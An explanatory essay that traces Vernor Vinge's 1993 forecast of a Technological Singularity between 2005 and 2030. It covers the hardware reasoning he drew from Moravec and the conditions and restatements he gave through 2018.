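# Vernor Vinge's 2030 date for the Singularity, from 1993 to his death in 2024

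## The 1993 forecast and the reasons for it

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. He taught at San Diego State University and had been selling fiction since 1964, according to *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview. In 1993 he forecast that technology would soon produce greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Technological Singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those dates are the best-known part of the forecast.

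Vinge used the term "Technological Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of entities more intelligent than humans. He chose the word because he thought events after that point would be "completely unknowable", as he told Wired in remarks included in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the Internet. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, and could build their own successors.

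The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge's Singularity required superhuman intellect. Without it, he wrote, there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Rapid technological change alone would therefore not fulfil his forecast.

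### The 1983 article

Vinge first used the term "Singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for the word. He put it into print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine Omni. Vinge calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website.

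The passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces gives no year for the Singularity. Vinge wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." He added that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between for the world to stay intelligible, so he evidently expected the Singularity within a hundred years unless a disaster delayed it. "Soon" could therefore have meant 1995 or 2080, and nobody could have proved him wrong in his lifetime.

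### Two time claims in one essay

Vinge committed to dates ten years later. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute invited him to be a keynote speaker at VISION-21, a symposium on speculative technology held in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. His essay is the first featured paper in the published proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993).

The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Thirty years from the symposium is March 2023, but that date applies only to having the means. Vinge wrote that the human era would end "shortly after", without saying how many years that meant.

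In the body of the essay, Vinge wrote that he believed the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and not only the means to create it, would occur during the next thirty years, which again points to 2023. He then added, in parentheses, the sentence he went on repeating: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The year 2030 is 37 years after 1993, so the two claims differ by seven years at the far end. They are compatible if "thirty years" was Vinge's expectation and the 1993 window was his margin of error. His forecast can therefore be quoted as a prediction of 2023, from the abstract, or as a limit of 2030, from the parenthesis. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version that Vinge published in the magazine Whole Earth Review that winter, omits the abstract.

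Vinge added the fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated every year, so its deadline never arrives. Vinge called this a "relative-time ambiguity", and giving calendar years removes it.

But Platt's remark can also be read more harshly, as saying that people who made this forecast had been wrong every time so far, which is some reason to doubt the next person who makes it. Naming 2005 and 2030 does not answer that objection. Vinge himself quoted one such failed forecast, by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. By naming 2005 as his own earliest date, Vinge implied that Good would turn out wrong, though he did not say so.

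The essay comes closest to a reply when Vinge writes that it is "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence from computers until they are as powerful as a human brain. If that is right, the enthusiasts of the 1960s failed because their machines were far too weak, and their failure is weaker evidence against a forecaster who waits for the machines to catch up. The case for the dates then depends on when computers would become that powerful.

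### The hardware argument

Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the trend in computer hardware, which he wrote had followed a remarkably steady curve for several decades. He cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec, who was also a keynote speaker in Ohio, wrote in *The Universal Robot*, his paper in the same NASA volume, that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which is a doubling about every two years. He expected work already under way in laboratories to sustain this rate for at least several more decades.

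To get a date from the trend in computing power, Moravec had to estimate how much power would match the human brain. He started with the retina, which he described as the best-understood major circuit in the human nervous system. Its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job for machines. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion computations per second to produce the same results as the retina at the same speed, roughly the power of a Cray 2, then a leading supercomputer. Extrapolating to the whole brain, he arrived at ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Crays.

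The extrapolation is the weak step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec said the figure covered the things that nervous systems do extremely well, such as seeing and moving. By his account, an average computer of the day was already a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, but a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

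These numbers can be used to estimate the date of hardware parity, when computers match the estimated raw processing power of a brain. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, a ten-thousandfold increase takes about 27 years. The largest machines needed that increase when Cray released the Cray 2 in 1985, so they would reach parity around 2012. An average computer in 1993 needed a millionfold increase, which would take forty years, until about 2033.

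Vinge's other evidence was an August 1992 workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Kurt Thearling told him about it in a personal communication. Most of the participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of the brain's computing power. At Moravec's rate, computers would close that gap in twenty years at most, well inside the majority's range.

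Another minority disagreed much more sharply, suspecting that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the human brain. If the trend continued unbroken, closing that gap would take about 67 years, until nearly 2060. Vinge doubted the trend would last that long. Chips were becoming too complex to design without ever more automation, and he thought that if machines could not take over that work, the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would then have some very powerful hardware but nothing that ever "woke up". He said the same would follow if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, who had both argued against the possibility of thinking machines, were right.

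The workshop is weak evidence for a date. Its participants had come to discuss how to build a thinking machine, and Vinge noted that, given the workshop's title, their lack of sympathy for Searle and Penrose was no surprise. More important, they were estimating when hardware would match the brain, which is a different event from the Singularity. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and concluded that self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Yet his range for the Singularity ends in 2030, two years before the end of the majority's range for hardware parity alone. If parity had come as late as most of the participants allowed, AI could hardly have produced a Singularity on his schedule. Vinge did not explain in the essay how he got from the participants' dates to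 his own.

Moravec used the same curve but forecast later dates. He expected robots with roughly the competence of monkeys in the 2020s and machines with most human abilities in the 2030s. Robots able to replace people in every essential task appear in his paper under the heading "2050+". His dates were later partly because he was forecasting robots, which have to see and handle things, and he considered that much harder than reasoning.

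Moravec and Vinge both discussed at the symposium how software might follow from hardware. In the closing panel, Moravec said that the vision programs of the 1970s had been written by hand and never worked properly. With about a hundred times more computing power, the best programs now learned by adjusting thousands of internal settings until their performance stopped improving. Vinge said, similarly, that people on large software projects increasingly used tools to generate candidate solutions and kept the ones that worked. He accepted that the makers of an intelligent machine would not understand it, and compared them to parents. On this view, more computing power makes the software easier to find as well as faster to run, which would shorten the wait after parity, though neither speaker estimated by how much.

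### Four paths

AI was only one of the routes, or paths, by which Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise. He listed four:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

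Vinge was also more confident because there were several paths, so if one failed, the others would remain open. How much confidence this adds depends on how independent the paths are. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware. *Technological Singularity* (2013), an anthology reprint of the essay, adds in a note that the biological path depends on it indirectly. A stall in hardware would therefore have set back all four.

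Vinge grouped work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, meaning raising human intelligence by coupling people closely with computers. He thought it "very likely" a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Of the projects he suggested, he saw the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool moving fastest, and he wrote that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. This may be why he could name a year as early as 2005, even though most of the estimates he cited implied that no computer would have matched a brain by then.

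He also argued that politics would not delay the Singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else did it first.

### What "I'll be surprised if" commits him to

Vinge gave a range of dates and said he would be surprised if the event fell outside it, but he attached no probability. Someone may be surprised by an event they thought had a one in five chance, or a one in fifty chance, and these are very different forecasts. Good's earlier forecast was wrong, but it was clearer on this point, because "more probable than not" means a probability of more than half.

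Vinge also did not name a most likely year. The essay does not single out 2017, the middle of the window. He came closest in an aside, saying he would feel more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years "instead of twenty", which suggests a date around 2013.

Read strictly, the sentence is only about when the Singularity would happen, so it leaves out the case where it never does. Vinge took that case seriously in his pages on Searle, Penrose and the ten orders of magnitude, but he gave no odds for it. It is therefore unclear whether the lack of a Singularity by 2031 would count as the surprise he had in mind or as the other outcome he had described.

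The forecast's biggest gap is that it gives no test for whether the Singularity has occurred. Vinge may have thought none was necessary, since he expected a runaway that could transform the world within months or even days. That expectation fits an AI that redesigns itself, but it fits the human paths badly, because people who work ever more closely with their computers need not pass any obvious threshold. Vinge wrote that such users "may reasonably be considered" superhuman. An intelligence test would not settle the question either, because he thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written one.

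Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. To explain the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He did not say which of the two had to exist by 2030.

Vinge listed symptoms that would appear as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. If hardware levelled off in the early 2000s, that would be a sign that the Singularity was not approaching. These signs could show whether the world was moving in the direction Vinge expected, but they are too imprecise to show whether it was on time. His friends asked him about the timing, and Vinge (2010) answered in notes for a talk to an AI conference, where he kept the same years.

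## What Vinge said about the date from 2003 to 2024

Vinge repeated the 1993 window at least nine times between 2003 and 2018, always ending it in 2030. But he added conditions to the date that were not in the 1993 essay, and he revised his view of which paths were moving fastest and how long the transition might take.

### The restatements

The three most reliable restatements come from texts that Vinge wrote himself. In 2003 he annotated the 1993 essay, and in the note directly after the sentence about 2005 and 2030 he called the range still "reasonable". The anthology that reprints this note came out in 2013, so the remark can look ten years more recent than it is. The second text is Vinge's *Signs of the singularity* (2008), the closing essay in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report that the engineering magazine published in June of that year. The third is the set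 of notes that Vinge (2010) wrote for his talk at IAAI-10, an AI conference.

Four published interviews give his answers at length. Reason published *Superhuman Imagination* in May 2007, but Mike Godwin had interviewed Vinge for it, partly by email, in the weeks after a 2006 conference, so the answer is about a year older than its publication date. McCauley (2009) interviewed him for a science-fiction convention's newsletter in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, and Ottinger (2011) did so for the website Tor.com in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*. The latest is *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), a three-question interview in Think:Act Magazine, which the consulting firm Roland Berger publishes.

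The remaining restatements are second-hand. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, described the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where Bob Pisani of CNBC questioned Vinge about his forecast. Wood wrote the account the next day and put only the words "barring major human disasters" in quotation marks. In Wood's paraphrase, Vinge forecast that the Singularity would happen by 2030. This is stronger than saying that he would be surprised if it did not happen by then, and the stronger wording is probably Wood's.

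Vinge's remark from April 2009 comes from an interview in h+, a transhumanist magazine. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* and Reason's *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity and the End of Humanity* both quote the same condensed passage, including the narration around his words, so they count as one source.

The weakest evidence is from 2012. John Moravec, an education futurist (not the roboticist Hans Moravec), wrote in *The Singularity and schools* that Vinge still believed four pathways "could lead to the development of the Singularity by 2030". The year appears in Moravec's own sentence as interviewer, not in any of Vinge's quoted answers. Vinge did say "I'm still where I was in my 1993 essay", which sounds like an endorsement of the date if quoted alone, but he went on to define the Singularity and did not mention when it would come. Danaylov (2012), in *The Singularity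 and Schools*, reposted the interview that July, which adds no independent evidence.

| Date | Occasion | What Vinge said about the date | Conditions | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Note added to the 1993 essay | "I still think this time-range statement is reasonable" | None | Vinge, his own text |
| 2006, published May 2007 | Interview with Mike Godwin | Surprised if "before 2005—I'll stand by that!—or after 2030" | It may not happen at all | Reason, published interview |
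| June 2008 | Essay on the Singularity | "I'll stand by that claim", meaning 2030 | "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes" | IEEE Spectrum, his own text in an edited extract |
| October 25, 2008 | Singularity Summit | Still 2030, in paraphrase | "barring major human disasters" | Wood, report of a talk |
| April 2009 | Interview in h+ | "I'd personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030" | None in the quoted passage | Boing Boing, quoting a published interview |
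| October 12, 2009 | Norwescon newsletter | Repeated both years: "I think we're 'on track'" | No "catastrophic alternatives, such as nuclear war" | McCauley, published interview |
| July 15, 2010 | Talk at IAAI-10 | Repeated both years and kept "the time schedule shown above" | "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" | Vinge, his own notes |
| August 1, 2011 | Tor.com | "I'd be surprised if the Technological Singularity hasn't happened by 2030" | "Barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war" | Ottinger, published interview |
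| 2012 | Education Futures | "by 2030", in the interviewer's words only | None | Moravec, paraphrase in a published interview |
| April 3, 2018 | Roland Berger's magazine | "I'll be surprised if it hasn't happened by 2030" | "If such a development is possible", and no "civilization-ending catastrophes" | Think:Act Magazine, published interview |

Two of the interviewers suggested different deadlines to Vinge, but he adopted neither. In 2009 McCauley quoted the 1993 abstract's line about having the technological means "within thirty years", which points to 2023, and asked whether the world was still on track at roughly the halfway point. Vinge replied with the years 2005 and 2030. In 2011 Ottinger asked whether he still thought the Singularity would happen within 20 to 30 years, which would have meant between 2031 and 2041. Vinge answered 2030. As he had intended, using calendar years kept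 the forecast from sliding forward.

Vinge mentioned 2005, the early end of his window, less often once it had passed. In 2006 he joked that he stood by "not before 2005", which was by then a safe claim. Of his later restatements, only those of October 2009 and July 2010 include 2005.

Other writers made the forecast sound firmer or looser than it was. John Horgan, a science journalist who contributed a sceptical article to the same special report, wrote that the Singularity would come "no later than 2030, according to Vinge". That leaves out the catastrophe condition and the possibility of a surprise. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* summarised Vinge's essay as claiming that any of five scenarios could happen by 2030, which is much weaker than what he wrote.

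### The catastrophe condition

The 1993 sentence and the 2003 note make no exception for disasters. Vinge made this exception in talks before he attached it to the date. In April 2005 he presented four scenarios for the future of computing at USENIX, a conference for computing professionals. In his notes, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters". That September, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he wrote that it was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. Neither set of notes gives a year for it.

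In October 2009 and again in July 2010, Vinge made two claims without remarking on how they differ. He ranked the Singularity as the most likely non-disaster, which could be true even if its probability were only one in five, provided that every other non-disaster was less likely. He also said that he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophes, which implies that it is likely if no catastrophe occurs.

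He told Godwin in 2006 which disasters he had in mind. He thought the most likely threat to civilisation was nuclear war between nation-states, especially if they returned to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War strategy in which each side could destroy the other. He called the years from 1970 to 1990 a "narrow passage", when states might have fired tens of thousands of weapons within days. He said a return to that strategy, combined with climate and water problems, would be a "civilization killer". If states avoided such a war and no Singularity came, he expected terrorism to become an existential threat eventually. He discussed these dangers in a separate answer in the Reason interview, after the one about the date.

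In the IEEE Spectrum essay of June 2008, and again at the Singularity Summit that October, Vinge made his date conditional on there being no catastrophe. He repeated the condition in the Norwescon interview of October 2009, telling McCauley, "I'd amend my timeline statement to exclude catastrophic alternatives, such as nuclear war." This is the only restatement in which he openly called the condition an amendment. The h+ remark of April 2009 doesn't include it, but that remark survives in a condensed passage, so the omission is poor evidence that he had dropped the condition.

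He never defined how bad a catastrophe had to be. A pandemic that killed millions would fit Wood's phrase, "major human disasters", but not the 2018 phrase, "civilization-ending catastrophes". The only example he gave alongside the date was nuclear war, which suggests that he meant the more severe kind. He also said in 2018 that a catastrophe could "prevent or postpone" the Singularity, so he did not assume that a disaster would rule it out permanently.

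### "If such a development is possible"

Vinge had accepted since 1993 that the Singularity might never happen, and he repeated this to Godwin. In a 2003 interview for the magazine Strange Horizons, he told the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke that it "may not happen at all". Each time, he raised this possibility separately from the date. In 2018 he combined the two, saying that if superhuman intelligence is possible, he would be surprised not to see it by 2030.

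As Vinge worded it in 2018, the forecast does not apply to a world in which superhuman intelligence is impossible. His 1993 sentence had left unclear how to treat the case where the Singularity never comes.

The new condition fits less well with the rest of his answer, in which he said that catastrophes were "all that could prevent or postpone" the event. In 2006 he had named two other obstacles, which he considered less likely than a physical disaster. People might never work out how to organise powerful hardware into a mind, or the brain might be far more powerful than Hans Moravec had estimated.

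Vinge had worried about the software obstacle for some time, and in another note added to the 1993 essay he called it the strongest argument against the possibility of the Singularity. He illustrated it with a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software could do. If that barrier were permanent, the Singularity would be impossible in practice, and the 2018 condition would cover that case.

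The hardware obstacle is harder to reconcile with Vinge's 2018 answer, which does not allow for it. Vinge told Godwin that if the highest estimates of what a neuron can compute were right, computers would catch up "significantly further into the future". Underestimating neurons could therefore delay the Singularity past 2030 without making it impossible, and without any catastrophe.

### Changes in how it would happen

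Blaschke also asked Vinge whether his conception of the Singularity had changed. Vinge answered that his weighting of the technologies that might cause it had changed, but that the basic idea had not. He did not say which technologies he now gave more or less weight, though his later interviews make this clearer.

By 2005 Vinge had added another path to his original four, "fine-grained distributed systems", which he later called Digital Gaia. The microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects would form a network so effective that it would count as a superhuman being. He thought this was the strangest path because it resembled animism, with reality itself waking up. He listed it as a fifth scenario in the 2008 essay, and in his 2010 notes he called it a "clearcut, credible path" and left biology off the list.

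In October 2009 Vinge told McCauley that networked embedded systems were doing very well and that "Pure AI has been in eclipse", though he thought the supercomputers of the following decade might produce surprises. In 2012, when John Moravec asked which path to the Singularity was most likely, Vinge talked about embedded processors and about the Internet combined with its human users. He added that no single computer yet had human-level intelligence, although he expected one to. In 2018 he again described AI as one of several paths, without ranking them.

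Vinge's date stayed the same as the leading path changed because his forecast did not depend on a single technology. He told McCauley that different paths might seem to lead from year to year, and in 2008 he wrote that he expected some combination of them.

Vinge also came to allow for a much slower transition than the runaway described in the 1993 essay. In the notes he added later, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", lasting a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which would take decades or perhaps more than a century. In 2018 he said a soft takeoff would take years or decades.

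A slow transition makes the date harder to interpret. If one began in 2025 and ended in 2060, the Singularity would have happened by 2030 only if we count from its beginning. Vinge did not settle this in any of his restatements. In his notes from September 2005, he conceded that the beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be "a matter of debate". In the 2008 essay, he wrote that if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, people could still argue about whether the Singularity had happened.

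### Possible exceptions

One interview appears to give a different year. Peter Moon of the technology news service IDG Now! interviewed Vinge in May 2007, and IT World Canada ran an English version under the headline *AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020*. A Linux.com item with the same title (2007), dated May 8, links to a copy at Computerworld Australia. According to the interview's introduction, Vinge thinks the Singularity "would come anytime after 2020". A Hungarian summary credited to SG repeats this.

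Vinge does not mention 2020 in any of his printed answers. When Moon asked whether he still believed in the coming Singularity, Vinge called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome of the next few decades". He may have mentioned 2020 in a part of the conversation that Moon did not print. Even then, he would only have moved the earliest likely date from 2005 to 2020 and left the 2030 limit unchanged.

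Moon also asked about *Rainbows End*, Vinge's 2006 novel, which takes place in 2025. Vinge replied that it was about the most plausible non-catastrophic version of 2025 he could think of. In the novel, almost everyone is online through wearable computers, and humanity is on the brink of a transformation. This hints that in 2007 he expected the Singularity, if it came on time, near the end of the window, though a novelist also needs a world that readers can understand.

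The phrase "next few decades" is harder to reconcile with 2030, since three decades from 2007 is 2037. It also appears in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's report of a talk Vinge gave to the Long Now Foundation in February 2007. Brand writes that Vinge began by declaring that a Singularity in the next few decades was still the most likely outcome. Vinge's own notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), have the vaguer "fairly near future". These remarks alone would allow a date after 2030, but Vinge gave 2030 to Godwin in 2006 and again in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, so he was more likely speaking loosely than revising the forecast.

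Other interviews from the period contain no date. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban published the transcript of a March 2008 conversation with Vinge. Asked about the fifteen years since the NASA talk, Vinge said that progress towards the Singularity had continued "without too many great surprises". In 2012 he appeared on The Geek's Guide to the Galaxy, a podcast on Wired's website. In the printed version, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he describes five paths to the Singularity but gives no year, and the hosts do not ask for one.

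Recordings of some long conversations survive and could contain further restatements. Danaylov (2011) released an interview of more than an hour, *Vernor Vinge*, and the blog post *My interview with Vernor Vinge* (2012) announced another, held at Google.

### After 2018

The last known dated restatement is the Roland Berger interview of April 2018. Vinge's list of his talks and essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, ends in spring 2013, with a talk to a student computing club.

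Mark Pesce, who hosts the podcast The Next Billion Seconds, interviewed Vinge in 2019. He released the recording again in *VALE* (Pesce, 2024) on March 22, 2024, the day after Vinge died. The episode's description calls it one of Vinge's last interviews and mentions the 1993 talk and his thinking about the Singularity, but gives no year for the event. There appears to be no published transcript, so it is unclear whether he repeated the 2030 date.

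The last known evidence that Vinge held to 2030 is from 2018, six years before his death. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sixteen months before he died, but he is not known to have commented on what it meant for his date. He may have kept the date, changed it or stopped thinking about it.

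## The case for leaving the date alone

In 2006 and 2009, Vinge told interviewers that he thought the world was still on track for the Singularity. His first reason was hardware, the only part of the 1993 forecast that had a schedule.

### Hardware on schedule

Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's processing power by scaling up from the retina. In the Reason interview, Vinge combined this estimate with Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of new chips doubles every 18 months to two years. By Moravec's estimate, the brain had far more processing power than the computers of the day, so Vinge found the failures of AI up to then unsurprising. He thought it plausible that, if Moore's law lasted another decade or two, "very interesting A.I. developments might occur before 2030".

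On this view, decades of disappointing AI gave Vinge no reason to push the date back. But the conclusion, that interesting developments are plausible before 2030, is much more modest than his forecast. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by then.

In 1988 Moravec projected that hardware able to support roughly human levels of performance would exist by 2010, as Vinge recalled in his IEEE Spectrum essay. In his notes for the IAAI talk, Vinge called 2010 "a good year for assessment" of this hardware argument and wrote that computing had reached petaflops and still seemed to be on Moravec's track. A supercomputer first reached a petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations per second, in 2008. That is a hundred times the ten trillion operations per second that Moravec gave for the brain in 1993 and about ten times the higher figure he used later, so by his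 measure the largest computers had overtaken the brain on time.

Petaflop machines had not become intelligent, but Vinge had never expected hardware parity to be enough. He told Godwin that it would probably take "mucho human genius" to connect the parts, and that parity was only a reason to be more optimistic. The machines also cost around a hundred million dollars each in 2008, so few researchers could use one for the false starts he expected. In 2010, his 2030 date still left twenty years to develop the software.

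He also suspected that the software problem might be easier than it looked. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Vinge (2012) said that critics of an invention often raise a sound objection that turns out not to apply to the method that works. He had long thought that a robot able to clean a bachelor's bathroom that hadn't been prepared for it would come very close to qualifying as the Singularity, and had looked down on robots that needed sensors or markers in the room. He now thought this was a prejudice, because people also depend on surroundings that hundreds of millions of years of co-evolution have prepared for them.

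### Paths that traded places

Vinge's date did not depend on every path to the Singularity going well. In October 2009 he thought pure AI had lost ground while embedded networks were advancing rapidly, and he told McCauley that the world was still on track. In 2010 he called the breadth of projects that might lead to the Singularity one of the strongest arguments for its likelihood. By his count, they involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were contributing to it. According to Wood, Vinge explained at the 2008 Summit that these people were working for the economic gain from each small improvement, so the work did not depend on anyone believing in the Singularity.

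Suppose, for illustration, that each of four paths has a 40 percent chance of succeeding by 2030, and that the paths are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent. If AI is then ruled out, the chance falls only to 78 percent. A forecaster with these estimates could reasonably keep the same date after one field collapsed.

The real paths were less independent than this. They all relied on better hardware, and a general failure to write complex software would have hurt embedded networks as well as AI. The Internet combined with its users was the path least exposed to that risk, because people would supply much of the intelligence. In 2012 Vinge thought this path had a good chance of coming first. He described online projects in which volunteers searched large astronomical data sets and finished in 100 hours what the organisers had expected to take a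 year. In a protein-folding game, some players with no biological training were better than molecular biologists at seeing how proteins would fold.

These are impressive results, but they are weak evidence for a Singularity by 2030. The astronomy projects show that a crowd can do a lot of ordinary human work quickly, but not that it can think beyond human ability. The protein game is a better example, though the talent it uncovered belonged to individual people. The case for embedded networks was weaker still. Vinge estimated in 2012 that the world was about five percent of the way to having a processor in every artefact, but he gave no reason to think that a complete network would be superhumanly intelligent.

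By then he also thought that classical AI was going "very well", and he looked forward to more events like the success of Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. AI had gone from eclipse to rapid progress in three years, and the other paths were still advancing, but he had not changed the date. Leaving it alone was defensible, because 2030 was a limit and good news could have made him more confident of meeting it. But he attached no probability to the date, so nobody can tell whether his confidence rose.

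### The signs of failure

Vinge described what the world would look like if the Singularity were not coming, and he followed the relevant technologies. He told McCauley that his list of paths helped him organize what he watched, which included hardware performance, robotics, wearable computers and supercomputer simulations of the brain.

His earliest sign, from the 1993 essay, was a levelling off of hardware curves in the early 2000s. One important curve, processor clock speed, did level off at about that time. The number of basic steps a processor takes each second had risen from tens of millions in the early 1990s to more than three billion. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned four-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4, and clock speeds then rose very little for years.

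Clock speeds stalled because faster chips produced too much heat, not because of the failure to automate chip design that Vinge had described. Engineers could still design more complicated chips. Intel's first Pentium, in 1993, had about three million transistors, and by 2010 leading processors had more than a billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, and supercomputer builders connected many thousands of chips. The fastest supercomputer went from about 60 billion calculations per second in June 1993 to a petaflop in June 2008, a 17,000-fold increase. Moravec's rate of a thousandfold every twenty years would have given about 180-fold. Some of the difference came from buyers paying for larger machines, but performance had plainly not levelled off.

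A more worrying slowdown came later. The speed of the leading supercomputer increased about 33-fold between June 2008 and June 2013, but less than fourfold in the next five years, when Moravec's rate implied a five- to sixfold increase. This slowdown came a decade after the period Vinge had named, and growth continued at a lower rate. But it happened before he repeated the date in 2018, and he is not known to have discussed it.

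Parallel computing also made the software problem more important, since a program runs faster on many processors only if they can share the work. In the notes he added to the 1993 essay in 2003, Vinge had picked out two trends to watch: progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological methods to massively parallel systems.

In his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge explained how software failures could end hardware progress. In this scenario, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", projects meant to exploit powerful hardware would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Customers would then have little use for faster machines, and manufacturers would slow their improvement schedules. Moore's law would fail even though physics still allowed faster chips. Materials research would eventually stagnate too, partly for lack of new computers.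 Data storage and other simple, regular hardware would be the last to stop improving.

The first part of this sequence was already visible. According to Brand's account of the talk, Vinge pointed to huge software projects that had failed at the FBI, at the US tax authority and in air traffic control. But the next part did not follow, and demand for computing kept growing as people bought smartphones and companies built data centres. Clock speeds did stall, but the cause was physical and customers still wanted more computing power, which was almost the reverse of the failure Vinge had imagined.

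Vinge knew that failed projects were an ambiguous sign. In his replies to critics around 1998, which the economist Robin Hanson collected, he wrote that some such disasters would happen even if the Singularity was on its way. He suggested watching how people built large systems. If they kept relying on deterministic engineering, he would bet on failure. If "non-deterministic, biological approaches" began to appear on very powerful hardware, the world was probably heading for the Singularity, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal or biological terms.

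That meant roughly 2008 to 2013. In autumn 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells that learns from examples, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin after being trained on two graphics cards. The largest supercomputers were still running mostly conventional programs, so Vinge was somewhat early about "the most powerful systems". Even so, this is the best evidence in his favour, because he had predicted an unusual development, roughly when it would happen, and what it would mean.

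However, none of these signs could confirm 2030, because they only distinguish a world heading for a Singularity from one that will never have it. If the Singularity were coming in 2060, hardware demand would still have grown and neural networks could still have succeeded in 2012. In the 2007 talk, Vinge joked about nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. That is ten years after his date, but the joke was about a future in which the Singularity never happens, and he did not discuss one in which it was merely late.

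### A date taken from a trend

The main objection to Vinge's position is that he based the date largely on the trend in computer hardware, despite his own advice against forecasting from trends. At USENIX in April, Vinge (2005) told his audience, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and warned them against any "single grand projection". According to Wood, he said at the 2008 Summit that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed". In the same account, Wood reported Vinge's statement that he was sticking with 2030.

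He made a similar concession in print that year. In *Singular Simplicity*, a critique in the same special report as Vinge's IEEE Spectrum essay, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) described the Singularity as what you get if you take exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge agreed in his essay that making outright forecasts from trends invites embarrassment. He claimed only that a couple of trends, including improving hardware, raised the possibility of a Singularity. That claim didn't imply a date, but he stood by 2030 in the same essay.

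One could defend the date by arguing that Vinge was too dismissive of extrapolating from trends. A text published by the Hudson Institute argues that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolations have often predicted the future better than highly skilled scientists and engineers. Vinge could not easily use this defence himself, because he had told people to reject such extrapolations.

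In 2012 Vinge said that "at least half of a good reason for dating the singularity" was the Moore's law estimate combined with an estimate of the brain's computing power. He called both estimates "highly dubious" and added that nobody had a good idea of what software was needed.

The hardware numbers may be less of a problem than this suggests. The time to hardware parity is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the gap between brain and computer, so even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date fairly little. If computing power doubles every two years, a brain ten times more powerful than Moravec thought delays parity by less than seven years. An error in the doubling time matters more. If power doubled only every three years, closing the Cray 2's ten-thousandfold gap would take 40 years, and the largest machines would reach parity around 2025 instead of 2012,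 still before 2030.

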